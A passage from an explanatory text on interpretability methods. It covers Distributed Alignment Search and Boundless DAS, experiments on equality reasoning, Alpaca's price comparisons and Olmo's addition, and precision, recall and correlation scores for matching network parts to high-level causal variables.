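The first term in the brackets is the high-level model's output after the swap, and the second is the network's. CE is the cross-entropy, here minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the high-level model's answer. The loss has the same form as in IIT, but training changes only R, so researchers can use DAS to study a network that somebody else trained in the ordinary way.

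DAS minimises this loss instead of maximising IIA directly because IIA changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide gradient descent. We can see this by gradually rotating the axes of the Boolean network and repeating the swap that failed. O is −0.26 with no rotation, −0.06 at 10 degrees, 0.02 at 15 degrees and 0.08 at 20 degrees. O rises steadily, but the swap goes from failing to succeeding only when O passes zero. If the rotation is too large, other swaps fail. At 25 degrees, for example, copying V₁ from (true, false) into (true, true) should leave the answer true, but the network returns false.

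### Judging whether two pairs match

Geiger and colleagues then applied DAS to a task that psychologists use to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d, and the answer is true if (a = b) has the same truth value as (c = d). With letters for objects, AABB is true because both pairs match, ABCD is true because neither pair matches, and ABCC is false because only the second pair matches.

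The natural high-level model has two intermediate variables, one for whether the left pair matches and one for whether the right pair does, and outputs true if they are equal. If the base input is BBCD and the source input is ABCC, the left variable is true for the base and false for the source. Replacing the base's left value with the source's makes both variables false, so the output changes from false to true.

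A network can implement this model with separate neurons for the two relations. Geiger, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, builds one by hand for objects made of two numbers each. Four units in its first layer hold the positive parts of a − b and b − a, and four more do the same for c and d. Later layers add up the absolute differences within each pair, giving a total u for the left pair and v for the right, and compute

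$$|u - v| - 0.999999\,(u + v).$$

If exactly one pair matches, one total is zero, so |u − v| equals u + v. The result is then slightly above zero, and the network outputs "false". If both pairs match, the result is zero. If neither matches, |u − v| is less than u + v by twice the smaller total, so the result is negative. The network outputs "true" in these last two cases. With the first four units aligned with the left relation and the last four with the right, this network passed all 2,048 swaps in a test set.

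For the main experiment, the researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 or 32 units, starting from random weights. Each unit replaces negative values with zero. The objects are random vectors. After training on 1.92 million examples, the network got every answer right, including on vectors that were not in its training data, so it could not have memorised the objects.

The researchers compared three high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The first computes both relations. The second computes only the left relation and leaves the rest to the final step. The third stores only the first object's identity and leaves all the comparing to the final step. For each model, they made 640,000 examples to train the rotation. For the model with two relations, each example swapped in either one relation from one source or both relations from two different sources. The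 two answers were equally common, so a network that always gave the same answer would score 0.50.

The table gives IIA for the first two models. "Dimensions" is the number of rotated coordinates for each variable, and each score is the best of three searches.

| Units per layer, dimensions | Both relations: layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 | Left relation only: layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
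| 16 units, 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 units, 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 16 units, 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 32 units, 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 32 units, 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 32 units, 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Search over blocks of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
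| Neurons nearest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

In the first layer of the 16-unit network, DAS found two eight-dimensional subspaces that behave like the two relations on essentially every swap. Together they fill the layer, leaving no room for anything the high-level model ignores. The third model scored no higher than 0.55 in any layer at any size. The network therefore does not keep the first object in a separate linear subspace where an experimenter could swap it.

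The researchers computed these scores on the same examples they used to fit the rotation, which would normally make the scores less trustworthy. Memorisation could have contributed little here, because R contains 256 numbers for the smaller network and 1,024 for the larger, and the search fitted them to 640,000 examples.

The second model's high scores are compatible with the first model, because a network that computes both relations also computes the left one. The score of 0.90 for the left relation in the 16-unit network is surprisingly low. The test for both relations included swaps of the left relation alone, so the eight dimensions that carried it in the two-variable search should have scored close to 1.00 in this search too. Gradient descent probably stopped at a worse rotation in all three attempts. A low DAS score can therefore mean that the search missed a good alignment.

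### How strong is the comparison with neurons?

The last two rows of the table show the results without a free choice of rotation. In one comparison, the researchers tried blocks of adjacent neurons and kept the best. In the other, they took the learned rotation and replaced each of its directions with the nearest neuron. The best score for both relations was 1.00 with DAS, 0.60 with blocks and 0.73 with the nearest neurons. Most of the directions that DAS learned were far from any single neuron, which explains why replacing them with single neurons lowered the score so much.

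The search over blocks is weak evidence. Neurons in a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect those that carry a variable to be adjacent, and the nearest-neuron alignment beat the best block. The paper also reports the same row of block scores for its second experiment, which used a different task and network, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error.

Testing every set of 16 neurons out of the 32 was impractical. There are about 600 million such sets, and Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years. DAS took 502 seconds. The experiment shows that a researcher could easily have missed the relations by looking for them in sets of neurons, though an untested set might have passed.

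### A relation, or the two things related

A subspace that behaves like "a = b" under swaps might hold the truth value of the relation, or it might hold a and b themselves. Copying both objects from a source also copies their relation, so the test would pass either way. Similarly, if one unit in an adder holds x and another holds y, swapping both gives the output that a swap of x + y should give, even though the network has not yet added them.

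Geiger and colleagues tested for this by keeping the first rotation fixed and learning a second one inside the subspace for the left relation. They used the second rotation to look for a subspace half as large that behaves like the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored 0.50 or 0.51 at every size. They concluded that the network represents the relation in a form entirely abstracted from the objects.

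The subspace may contain more than a truth value, as the first layer of the hand-built network does. That layer holds the differences between the objects in each pair. The differences alone aren't enough to recover a or b, so the hand-built network would also fail a test for the first object. But they do contain other information, such as how far apart the two objects are. If the trained network works similarly, this would explain why one dimension per relation gave only 0.88 and eight gave 1.00. The swaps establish that the later layers treat the subspace as a truth value, and the second rotation rules out one alternative explanation of what it contains.

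That alternative was correct in the paper's second experiment. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The label depends on whether the first sentence's word entails the second's (as "dog" entails "mammal") and on whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS found a perfect alignment in the ninth layer, at the marker that opens the input. There, 256 of the 768 dimensions behaved like the entailment between the words, and another 256 behaved like the presence of negation. But a second rotation split the entailment subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so Geiger and colleagues described it as a data structure holding two words. A network can therefore have an IIA of 100% for a relation when it has only stored the items being related and will compute the relation later.

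### What a researcher has to supply

DAS can test only variables that the researcher has already thought of. The researcher needs a high-level model with named variables, and base and source inputs that differ in those variables, because the rotation is trained on the high-level model's outputs after each swap. The scores are also most informative when several hypotheses are compared. A score of 0.97 means more if a rival model reached 0.55 in the same network.

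The method assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. It also assumes, as Laird (2024) points out in *Distributed Alignment Search*, that the subspaces for different variables are perpendicular. If a network stores a variable along a curved surface, no rotation will isolate it and IIA will stay below 100%. Geiger and colleagues noted that any invertible, differentiable function could replace the rotation, but they expected such functions to be hard to find and seldom necessary, because the connections inside networks are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) later repeated the equality task with non-linear functions. Even a linear swap can give a false positive by changing the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

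The researcher also has to choose which layer to test, and in the equality network this choice determines the result. The two relations reach 1.00 in the first layer but 0.50 in the third, so a test of the third layer alone would have found no sign of the high-level model. By that layer, the network has probably merged the relations into its final answer, so no part of the layer carries either relation separately.

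The size of the layer also limits the method. A full rotation of 512 activations has about 260,000 entries, but one covering all the tokens of a text in BERT would have about 15 billion, so the researchers searched BERT only at the opening marker. Learning only the variable's directions is enough, however, and for a two-dimensional variable among 512 activations that means 1,024 numbers. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, implements DAS this way.

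Finally, the researcher chooses the number of dimensions for each variable before the search. A swap with too few dimensions transfers only part of the variable, as the score of 0.88 for a single dimension suggests, and one with too many may also transfer other information. The original method can only address this by repeating the search with different numbers of dimensions, which soon takes a lot of computation in large networks. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns the number of dimensions together with the rotation.

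## Testing rival algorithms for price comparison in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed Boundless DAS to study Alpaca, a general-purpose language model built by others. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, each of which produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token.

Alpaca must answer yes if an item costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. The prompt then gives the item's price, such as 3.50 dollars. All the amounts are random numbers from 0.00 to 9.99. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly after the researchers excluded ranges narrower than 2.50 or wider than 7.50 dollars, on which it made too many errors. They had trouble finding a suitable task because it had to involve an intermediate step, and the open models they tried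 in 2023 failed most tasks of that kind.

### Four ways to check a price

Wu and colleagues wrote four high-level models:

- Left Boundary has one true-or-false variable, for whether the price is above the lower bound. The final step checks the upper bound and combines the two results.
- Left and Right Boundary has one such variable for each bound and answers yes if both are true.
- Mid-point Distance finds the middle of the range and answers yes if the price is no further from it than half the width of the range. The researchers tested only the variable for the mid-point.
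- Bracket Identity stores the whole range as one variable and compares the price with it in the final step.

All four algorithms answer every question correctly, but their predictions differ when we copy a variable from the source into the base. Suppose the base has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the price 1.50, and the source has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the price 9.50. The answer to both is no. The source's price is above its lower bound, so copying the result of that check into the base makes both checks true and changes the answer to yes. If we copy the source's mid-point instead, the answer stays no, because the mid-point of 6.00 is 4.50 away from the base's price and half the width of the base's range is only 2.50. The answer also stays no if we copy the whole range, because 1.50 is not between 3.50 and 8.50.

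### Learning the size of the subspace

Ordinary DAS needs a separate search for each subspace size, so trying every size in a vector of 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 runs. Boundless DAS numbers the rotated coordinates from 1 to d and assigns variable j the coordinates between boundaries bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁. Gradient descent learns the boundaries and the rotation together.

A boundary that moved one whole coordinate at a time would change the loss in jumps, so the method starts with blurred boundaries. The k-th coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1,

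$$(M_j)_k = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\Big)\cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\Big),$$

where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β, the temperature, sets the amount of blur. The activations after the swap are

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\big(1-\textstyle\sum_j M_j\big)\circ R\,h_b + \sum_j M_j\circ R\,h_{s_j}\Big).$$

The small circle means multiplication entry by entry. A coordinate with a weight of 0.3 therefore takes 30% of its value from the source and 70% from the base.

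Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training. Suppose a variable occupies coordinates 0 to 200. At first, coordinate 190 has weight 0.54 and coordinate 210 has weight 0.44, so the boundary hardly separates them. By the end, their weights are 1 and 0. The loss is the same as in DAS. Before measuring IIA, the researchers set every weight to exactly 0 or 1, so the final test uses ordinary swaps.

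In successful searches, each variable's subspace shrank to 5 to 10% of the vector, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, while IIA held steady. In failed searches, the subspace shrank to nothing.

Each search covered a single token's vector in a single layer. The researchers tried seven layers, from 0 to 30 in steps of five, and every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They ran each search three times and kept the best result. Each search used 20,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on one graphics processor. The scores come from 1,000 separate examples.

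### Where Alpaca checks the bounds

The table gives the highest IIA that each model reached at any layer and token, with the approximate score for a random rotation.

| High-level model | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Random rotations score higher for the last two models because fewer of the swaps for those models should change the answer. Alpaca's mistakes also limit the scores, since the high-level models never make any. IIA can still slightly exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects an answer that Alpaca would otherwise get wrong. If we rescale the scores so that the random rotation is 0 and Alpaca's accuracy is 1, the two boundary models score above 1, while Mid-point Distance scores 0.40 and Bracket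 Identity scores 0.48.

The boundary models scored high only in the early and middle layers around the end of the price, and in the later layers at the last token, just before the answer. At layer 10 and token position 75, Left and Right Boundary scored 0.83. Scores were higher at position 75 than at any earlier position, which Wu and colleagues attribute to one or two further steps of processing after Alpaca reads the price. Scores dropped abruptly at positions 76 to 79. The researchers concluded that Alpaca has worked out both comparisons by about layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token. The scores fit that account, but the experiment did not trace the copying. The other two models showed no such pattern. They scored above the baseline at every position, but well above it at only a few.

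The researchers also tested Left and Right Boundary on 1,000 questions that Alpaca gets wrong. The highest IIA was still 0.71, and the scores across layers and tokens had a correlation of 0.84 with the earlier ones. Alpaca therefore seems to use the same two comparisons even when its answer is wrong.

### Random rotations and random weights

A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries, so the search might produce a good score by fitting its training examples instead of finding a variable. Wu and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they kept the learned boundaries but replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The score at layer 10 fell from 0.83 to 0.53, so a subspace of the right size is not enough to produce the higher score.

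The second control was to run the search on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random weights, which cannot do the task. IIA still reached 69% at some tokens, where always giving the most common answer would score 66%. The search had found directions that push the network towards "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and it could also find directions that push it towards "dog" or "give". These alignments scored 0% in all the tests on changed prompts and on a second network with different random weights. The rejected models' scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are therefore hardly better than the search can achieve on a network that cannot do the task.

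### Changing the bounds and the prompt

To test whether the alignments generalized beyond their training conditions, the researchers froze each learned rotation and changed the prompts. They learned the rotation for the Left Boundary variable on prompts with a fixed range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars, then tested it on prompts with a range of 2.51 to 5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on each. If the subspace encoded only whether a price was above 5.49, its value would have been false for almost every price in the new range. The result is therefore good evidence that the subspace encodes whether the price is above the lower bound given in the prompt.

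Putting an irrelevant sentence such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights" before the prompt lowered the highest IIA for Left and Right Boundary from 0.86 to 0.83. So did asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". With the new answer words, however, scores also fell in the top layers at the last token. The original alignment there had probably captured part of the answer word as well as the comparisons, so a high score there is weaker evidence for the two variables than a high score at layer 10.

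### What the comparison between rivals adds

A score of 0.86 could partly reflect the flexibility of the search or swaps that leave the answer unchanged. Comparing the four models controls for much of this, because all of them went through the same kind of search, at the same layers and tokens, in a network whose answers fit them equally well. If flexibility alone could produce high scores, Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity should have scored high too.

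Left Boundary's higher score is not evidence against Left and Right Boundary, since both can be true of one network, as in the equality task, and aligning two variables at once is harder. The main limit of the comparison is that the search began at the price, which comes after the range in the prompt. The tokens for the two bounds must carry the range, since copying all of them from the source at the input is the same as asking Alpaca about the source's range. The low score for Bracket Identity therefore shows only that the search found no single vector from the price onwards that carries the range. Alpaca might also compute a mid-point before it reads the price, though the high scores for the boundary checks make it unlikely that the answer depends on one.

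Rival algorithms can also all be partly right, as Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found using Boundless DAS in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*. In their task, a technician goes by "they", a customer mentioned afterwards goes by "she", and the language model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could recall the technician's pronoun, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the stereotypical "he". In all six language models searched, each mechanism reached an IIA of at least 0.60 in some layer. The researchers warn that two mechanisms can both score well just because they often predict the same pronoun.

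They therefore built datasets in which one mechanism gives a different answer from the other two, and tested each frozen rotation on every dataset. In Google's Gemma-2 9B, the rotation for the most recent pronoun scored 0.99 on the dataset built to isolate it and 0.12 and 0.00 on the others. The rotations for recall and stereotype were much harder to tell apart. Without these cross-tests, the scores would have looked like evidence for three separate variables, when there may be only two.

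### DAS on a shared benchmark

Wu and colleagues chose their own task, rivals and baselines, which makes it hard to compare their scores with those of other methods. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) sets common tasks. In its causal variable localisation track, competitors receive a high-level model and its variables, and must find a variable in a language model's activations. They submit an invertible function that maps the activations to new coordinates, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. The score is IIA, which MIB calls faithfulness, measured for the leaderboard on test questions that competitors never see.

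The track has five tasks:

- RAVEL asks for a city's continent, country or language.
- A multiple-choice task asks about facts stated in the prompt, such as the colour of a box. Its variables are the position of the right option and the letter to print.
- The arithmetic task uses two-digit sums, and its variable is the carried one.
- A set of school science questions has the same multiple-choice format.
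- The last task is to complete sentences with the right person's name.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported scores for the first three. The table shows a selection as percentages, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three columns are for Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and the last is for Gemma-2 2B.

| What the method swaps | Country | Position of right option | Carry (Llama) | Carry (Gemma) |
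|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole vector | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

DAS had the highest average in 13 of the 14 combinations of language model and variable, every one except the carry in Gemma. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, without being told which variable researchers are looking for. Its features had a lower average than plain neurons in all 12 combinations that included both. This is a poor result for a popular method, but it concerns only how well the features isolate variables that researchers chose in advance.

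In the shared task, a community competition built on MIB, one team improved on DAS by adding non-linear functions. Both of its methods raised the average score for the country variable in Llama from 58 to 70. For the carry variable, only one method has a reported score, 53, compared with 54 for DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough function can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the language model, and they ask for more controls before treating such gains as discoveries. The team's simpler method did about as well as its more flexible one, so flexibility alone probably does not explain the improvement. The leaderboard stayed open to new methods after the competition.

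### A search for the carry digit

The carry, where DAS had its least convincing results on MIB, caused further problems in a later experiment. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model whose developers also released checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. Dalton ran Boundless DAS on the checkpoint from after training on example answers and on the final one, from after reinforcement learning. Both write out their working before they answer.

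Each swap was meant to change only the carry into one column. For example, suppose the base is 2345 + 1213 = 3558, where nothing carries into the tens column, and the source is 5119 + 3439 = 8558, where a one does. Copying the carry from the source should change the base's answer to 3568. A swap counted as a success only if the model produced exactly the predicted answer.

Dalton trained the search on 1,024 pairs of four-digit sums, tried four layers and two positions in the written working, and chose the combination of layer and position that did best on 256 other pairs. On 64 held-out pairs, the swaps succeeded for one pair (1.6%) in the earlier checkpoint and eight (12.5%) in the final one. The learned subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions, compared with 5 to 10% in the successful searches on Alpaca. Even so, most swaps did not change the target digit correctly, and in the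 earlier checkpoint 37.5% of swaps altered other digits.

These percentages can't be compared with Alpaca's because the two tests have different baselines. The price task has two possible answers, so a random rotation scores about 50%. In the carry test, every swap should change the answer to a specific number, so a subspace with no effect on the answer would score zero. The search found little even relative to that baseline of zero.

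### What a low score can mean

The simplest explanation of a low score is that the high-level model is wrong. Olmo might add numbers without a separate variable for each carry, for instance by combining several rules of thumb. Probes do not settle whether it has these variables. Their accuracy in reading the incoming carry at the end of the prompt was 71% in the earlier checkpoint and 74% in the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Their accuracy was close to that baseline two-thirds of the way through the written working. Dalton also pushed activations along the direction the probe had learned, but this did not make the model favour the answer with the changed carry.

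A second explanation is that the researcher searched in the wrong place, as with the third layer of the equality network. Large language models have many more places to search, and a variable may be spread over several tokens or layers, so swapping one vector cannot capture it. Olmo may also use a carry that appears in its earlier output. A swap inside a later vector would leave that text unchanged, so later steps could still use the original carry.

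The variable may also be in the right place but in a form that the method cannot find, such as along a curved surface. Or gradient descent may have stopped at a poor rotation, as it probably did once in the equality task. Too few examples could also lead to a poor rotation. Dalton's search used about a twentieth as many examples as the search on Alpaca, for a rotation of the same size.

Swapping whole vectors can help separate these explanations, because it needs no rotation and works for any form of encoding. If a whole-vector swap has the predicted effect where DAS fails, the search is probably at fault. Dalton tried such a swap on 64 pairs, replacing all the activations in one late layer for the eight tokens before the target column. The swap never produced the predicted answer, and it left the other digits intact in 92% of cases. A curved encoding or a bad rotation therefore can't explain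 the failure at that layer and those tokens. Either the carry has its effect elsewhere or Olmo does not use one in the way the high-level model assumes. The DAS subspaces were in a different layer, however, so this result doesn't explain why DAS failed there.

A high score is therefore stronger evidence for a causal structure than a low score is against it. Wu and colleagues argue that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one, but that a failed search does not prove the structure is missing. An intermediate score is even harder to interpret, because a network may follow the high-level model on only some kinds of input.

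## Scoring matches by precision and recall on data with a known graph

Interchange intervention accuracy scores one proposed alignment at a time. A high score for one variable does not show how many of the high-level model's other variables the network lacks, or how many of the network's parts match nothing in that model. Two scores borrowed from information retrieval measure both. Alignment precision is the share of the network's units or factors that match some variable in the high-level model. Alignment recall is the share of the high-level model's variables that match some unit or factor.

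An early study that scored networks this way came from cancer biology. Mutations disturb signalling proteins inside a cell, these proteins affect one another, and the disturbance eventually changes which genes are active. Biologists can measure the mutations and the gene activity, but usually not the states of the proteins in between. In *Learning Latent Causal Structures with a Redundant Input Neural Network*, Young, Andrews and colleagues (2020) asked whether a trained network's hidden nodes would come to represent these unmeasured states. Nobody has a complete map of a real cell's signalling to check against, so the team simulated data from a causal graph they had drawn themselves.

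### From a hidden node to a binary vector

The graph has 16 inputs, which represent mutations, and 16 outputs, which represent gene activity. Two layers of latent (unmeasured) variables lie between them. Each input acts directly on one latent variable, which can be in either layer. Each latent variable influences a particular set of outputs. The researchers arranged the outputs in a 4 × 4 grid so that these sets form recognisable shapes, such as a plus sign or a small square. The latent variables have seven distinct shapes, two of which combine other shapes.

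The Redundant Input Neural Network, or RINN, feeds a fresh copy of the inputs into every hidden layer, because a mutation can act at any level of the pathway. If x is the input and h with the superscript i is the i-th hidden layer, then

$$h^{(i)} = \phi\big([h^{(i-1)}, x]\,W_i + b_i\big),$$

where the square brackets join two vectors end to end, W and b are the layer's weights and biases, and φ is a fixed non-linear function. Training also penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes most weights close to zero, so that the remaining ones can be read as arrows in a causal graph.

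To score a trained network, Young and colleagues turned each hidden node into a list of 16 ones and zeros:

1. Multiply the weight matrices from the node's layer to the output. The node's row in the product contains 16 numbers, one for its influence on each output.
2. Take absolute values, then replace every number above a threshold with 1 and every other number with 0.
3. Compare the result with the corresponding vector for each latent variable in the true graph. The two match if they differ in at most one of the 16 places.

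For example, suppose a node has a weight of 2 to a node in the next layer, which has weights of 0.6 and −0.5 to two outputs. The first node's influence on the outputs is 1.2 and −1.0, and a threshold of 0.4 on the absolute value turns both into 1. The product of the weights leaves out the non-linear functions, so it describes the paths from a node to the outputs but not how the node affects them for a particular input.

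A true pattern counts as found if at least one node matches it. A non-zero vector that matches no true pattern is a false positive, and repeats of the same false positive count once. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

In an ordinary deep network trained on noiseless data, the hidden nodes matched six of the seven patterns and produced no others. They missed the combination of the plus sign and the small square. The network's precision was therefore 6/6 = 1.00 and its recall was 6/7 = 0.86. A RINN trained on noisier data also found six of the true patterns but produced four that were not in the true graph, so its precision was 6/10 = 0.60 and its recall was again 0.86.

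The second result depends on borderline cases. Young and colleagues say elsewhere that the same network has "3 or 4" false positives, and with three the precision would be 0.67. One of the six matches barely met the threshold, and without it recall would have been 5/7 = 0.71.

### Equal predictions, unequal structure

The researchers compared the RINN with four other methods. The first was an ordinary deep network with the same penalty on its weights. The second was a RINN trained by an evolutionary search over a few allowed weight values instead of by gradient descent. The third was a deep belief network, which learned to compress and reconstruct the outputs without seeing the inputs. The fourth, DM, is a causal discovery algorithm that uses statistical tests instead of a neural network. The simulated graph violates some of DM's assumptions.

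The table gives precision and recall for the hidden nodes. The neural network values are averages over the ten trained networks that best combined low error with small weights. The last two datasets mix the simulated variables with hundreds of real mutations and gene measurements from tumours.

| Simulated data | RINN | Ordinary network | Evolved RINN | Deep belief network | DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
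| Inputs switch latent variables off, no noise | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| Linear with Gaussian noise | 0.65 / 0.87 | 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.41 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| Noisy OR | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| Noisy OR, XOR and AND | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.44 / 0.74 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.29 / 0.29 |
| OR among tumour data | 0.37 / 0.63 | 0.29 / 0.59 | – | 0.08 / 0.06 | – |
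| OR, XOR and AND among tumour data | 0.53 / 0.80 | 0.57 / 0.74 | – | 0.04 / 0.16 | – |

The RINN had the highest recall on every dataset. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was much higher than the ordinary network's only on the linear data, where it averaged 0.74 compared with 0.37. On the noiseless data, the gap was smaller (0.96 compared with 0.87) but still larger than the variation among the ten networks. On the other four datasets, the differences in F1 were smaller than that variation.

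Accuracy is a poor guide to how much of the true structure a network has recovered. On the linear data, the two kinds of network had almost the same test error, 9.19 and 9.31, although one recovered about twice as many of the latent variables as the other. On the data with OR, XOR and AND, the evolved networks had the lowest error, 0.41 against 0.45 for the RINN and the ordinary network, but their F1 score was only 0.55, while the other two scored above 0.80.

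Young and colleagues also scored the input nodes, where DM shows why one score is not enough. On all four datasets where they ran it, its recall was 1.00 but its precision was between 0.31 and 0.69, meaning that it found every pattern but also reported many that were not there.

The scores may be optimistic. For each method and dataset, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the ten networks the best F1 score, which requires knowing the true graph. The scores also do not depend on the order of the nodes, so a network could find all seven patterns but connect them wrongly. The researchers write that they very rarely saw this in the hundreds of networks they looked through.

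Another limitation is that the vector describes only a node's effect on the outputs. When several mutations act on the same latent variable, each influences the same outputs as that variable. A hidden node that relays just one of these mutations therefore has the same vector as a node that combines them all, and counts as a match for the variable. The penalty on weights discourages such copying, but the score does not show when it happens.

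### Three matches out of six factors

The same two scores apply to any way of dividing up a network and any rule for declaring a match. Let F be the set of factors under examination, which may be neurons, directions or learned features, and let V be the set of variables in the high-level model. Let M be the set of pairs (f, v) in which factor f matches variable v. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{f \in F : (f,v)\in M \text{ for some } v\}|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{v \in V : (f,v)\in M \text{ for some } f\}|}{|V|}.$$

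Recall is closer than precision to what causal abstraction requires, because the network may have parts that the high-level model leaves out. A valid abstraction can therefore have low precision, which means that much of the network does something the model does not describe, or does nothing.

Precision and recall depend on which matches are counted. Suppose a network has six factors, the high-level model has four variables, and three factors each match a different variable. Precision is then 3/6 and recall is 3/4. Now suppose an experimenter swaps each matched factor between inputs, and swapping one of them has no effect even where the high-level model predicts a change. That factor carries information about its variable, but the network does not seem to use it. Excluding this match lowers precision to 2/6 and recall to 2/4.

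Suppose instead that a fourth factor is a duplicate of one of the three. The table adds three common ways to treat it.

| What counts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three one-to-one matches | 3/6 | 3/4 |
| Only those matches that have the predicted effect when swapped | 2/6 | 2/4 |
| A fourth factor is a duplicate, and both copies count as matches | 4/6 | 3/4 |
| A fourth factor is a duplicate, and the extra copy counts as an error | 3/6 | 3/4 |
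| A fourth factor is a duplicate, and the two copies count as one factor | 3/5 | 3/4 |

Young and colleagues counted nodes with the same pattern as one, so a network with many copies of a few correct patterns can have perfect precision.

Duplicates can also cause the swap test to miss a variable that the network uses. If later layers average the two copies, swapping one moves the average only halfway, and the output may stay the same. The experimenter would have to swap both copies together.

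Splitting a variable across factors has the opposite effect on the count. If the fourth variable in the example is spread over two factors and neither resembles it closely enough alone, one-to-one matching still gives a precision of 3/6 and a recall of 3/4. If a group of factors can match a variable, recall rises to 4/4, and precision rises to 5/6 if the group counts as two factors or 4/5 if it counts as one. In the equality task, a one-to-one search for a single neuron per relation would probably have missed both relations.

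The effect of a threshold depends on what it controls. If F stays fixed, a stricter rule for a match cannot raise either score, because it cannot add matches. Raising the threshold for how active a factor must be to belong to F removes weak factors from the denominator, which often increases precision. It may also remove the only factor that matches some variable, which lowers recall. Changing the threshold for influence vectors can raise or lower the scores, because it changes the patterns themselves.

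### Correlation and mixing

Many researchers avoid a yes-or-no rule for matches and measure how closely each factor follows a variable. The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs factors with variables one to one, in the way that gives the highest average correlation. For m true variables z and m learned factors ẑ,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\mathrm{corr}\big(z_i,\hat z_{\pi(i)}\big)\big|,$$

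where π ranges over all ways to pair them. It ignores the order, sign and scale of the factors.

The MCC can be high even when each hidden unit mixes the variables. In the small Boolean network whose hidden units mix p and q by a rotation of 20 degrees, each unit has a correlation of 0.94 with its nearer variable if the four inputs are equally common. With a rotation of 45 degrees, each unit would mix both variables equally, and the MCC would still be 0.71.

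Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) provide this kind of baseline in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. Their method tries to learn a high-level model from low-level measurements without a researcher proposing one. It assumes that a few hidden factors carry all the influence between the measured variables, and that each factor has at least one measured cause and one measured effect that it shares with no other factor. They tested it on simulated data with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. In a set of six experiments, the MCC ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. When they randomly rotated either the true or the learned factors so that the two sets no longer lined up, the MCC was still between 0.58 and 0.70. A score of 0.73 is therefore a much weaker result than it would be if misaligned factors scored near zero.

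They also report R², the share of variance in each true factor that a regression on all the learned factors explains. R² doesn't fall when factors are mixed, as long as the regression can unmix them. In one experiment with three factors, R² was 1.00 but the MCC was 0.88, so the learned factors contained all the information about the true ones but didn't match them one to one.

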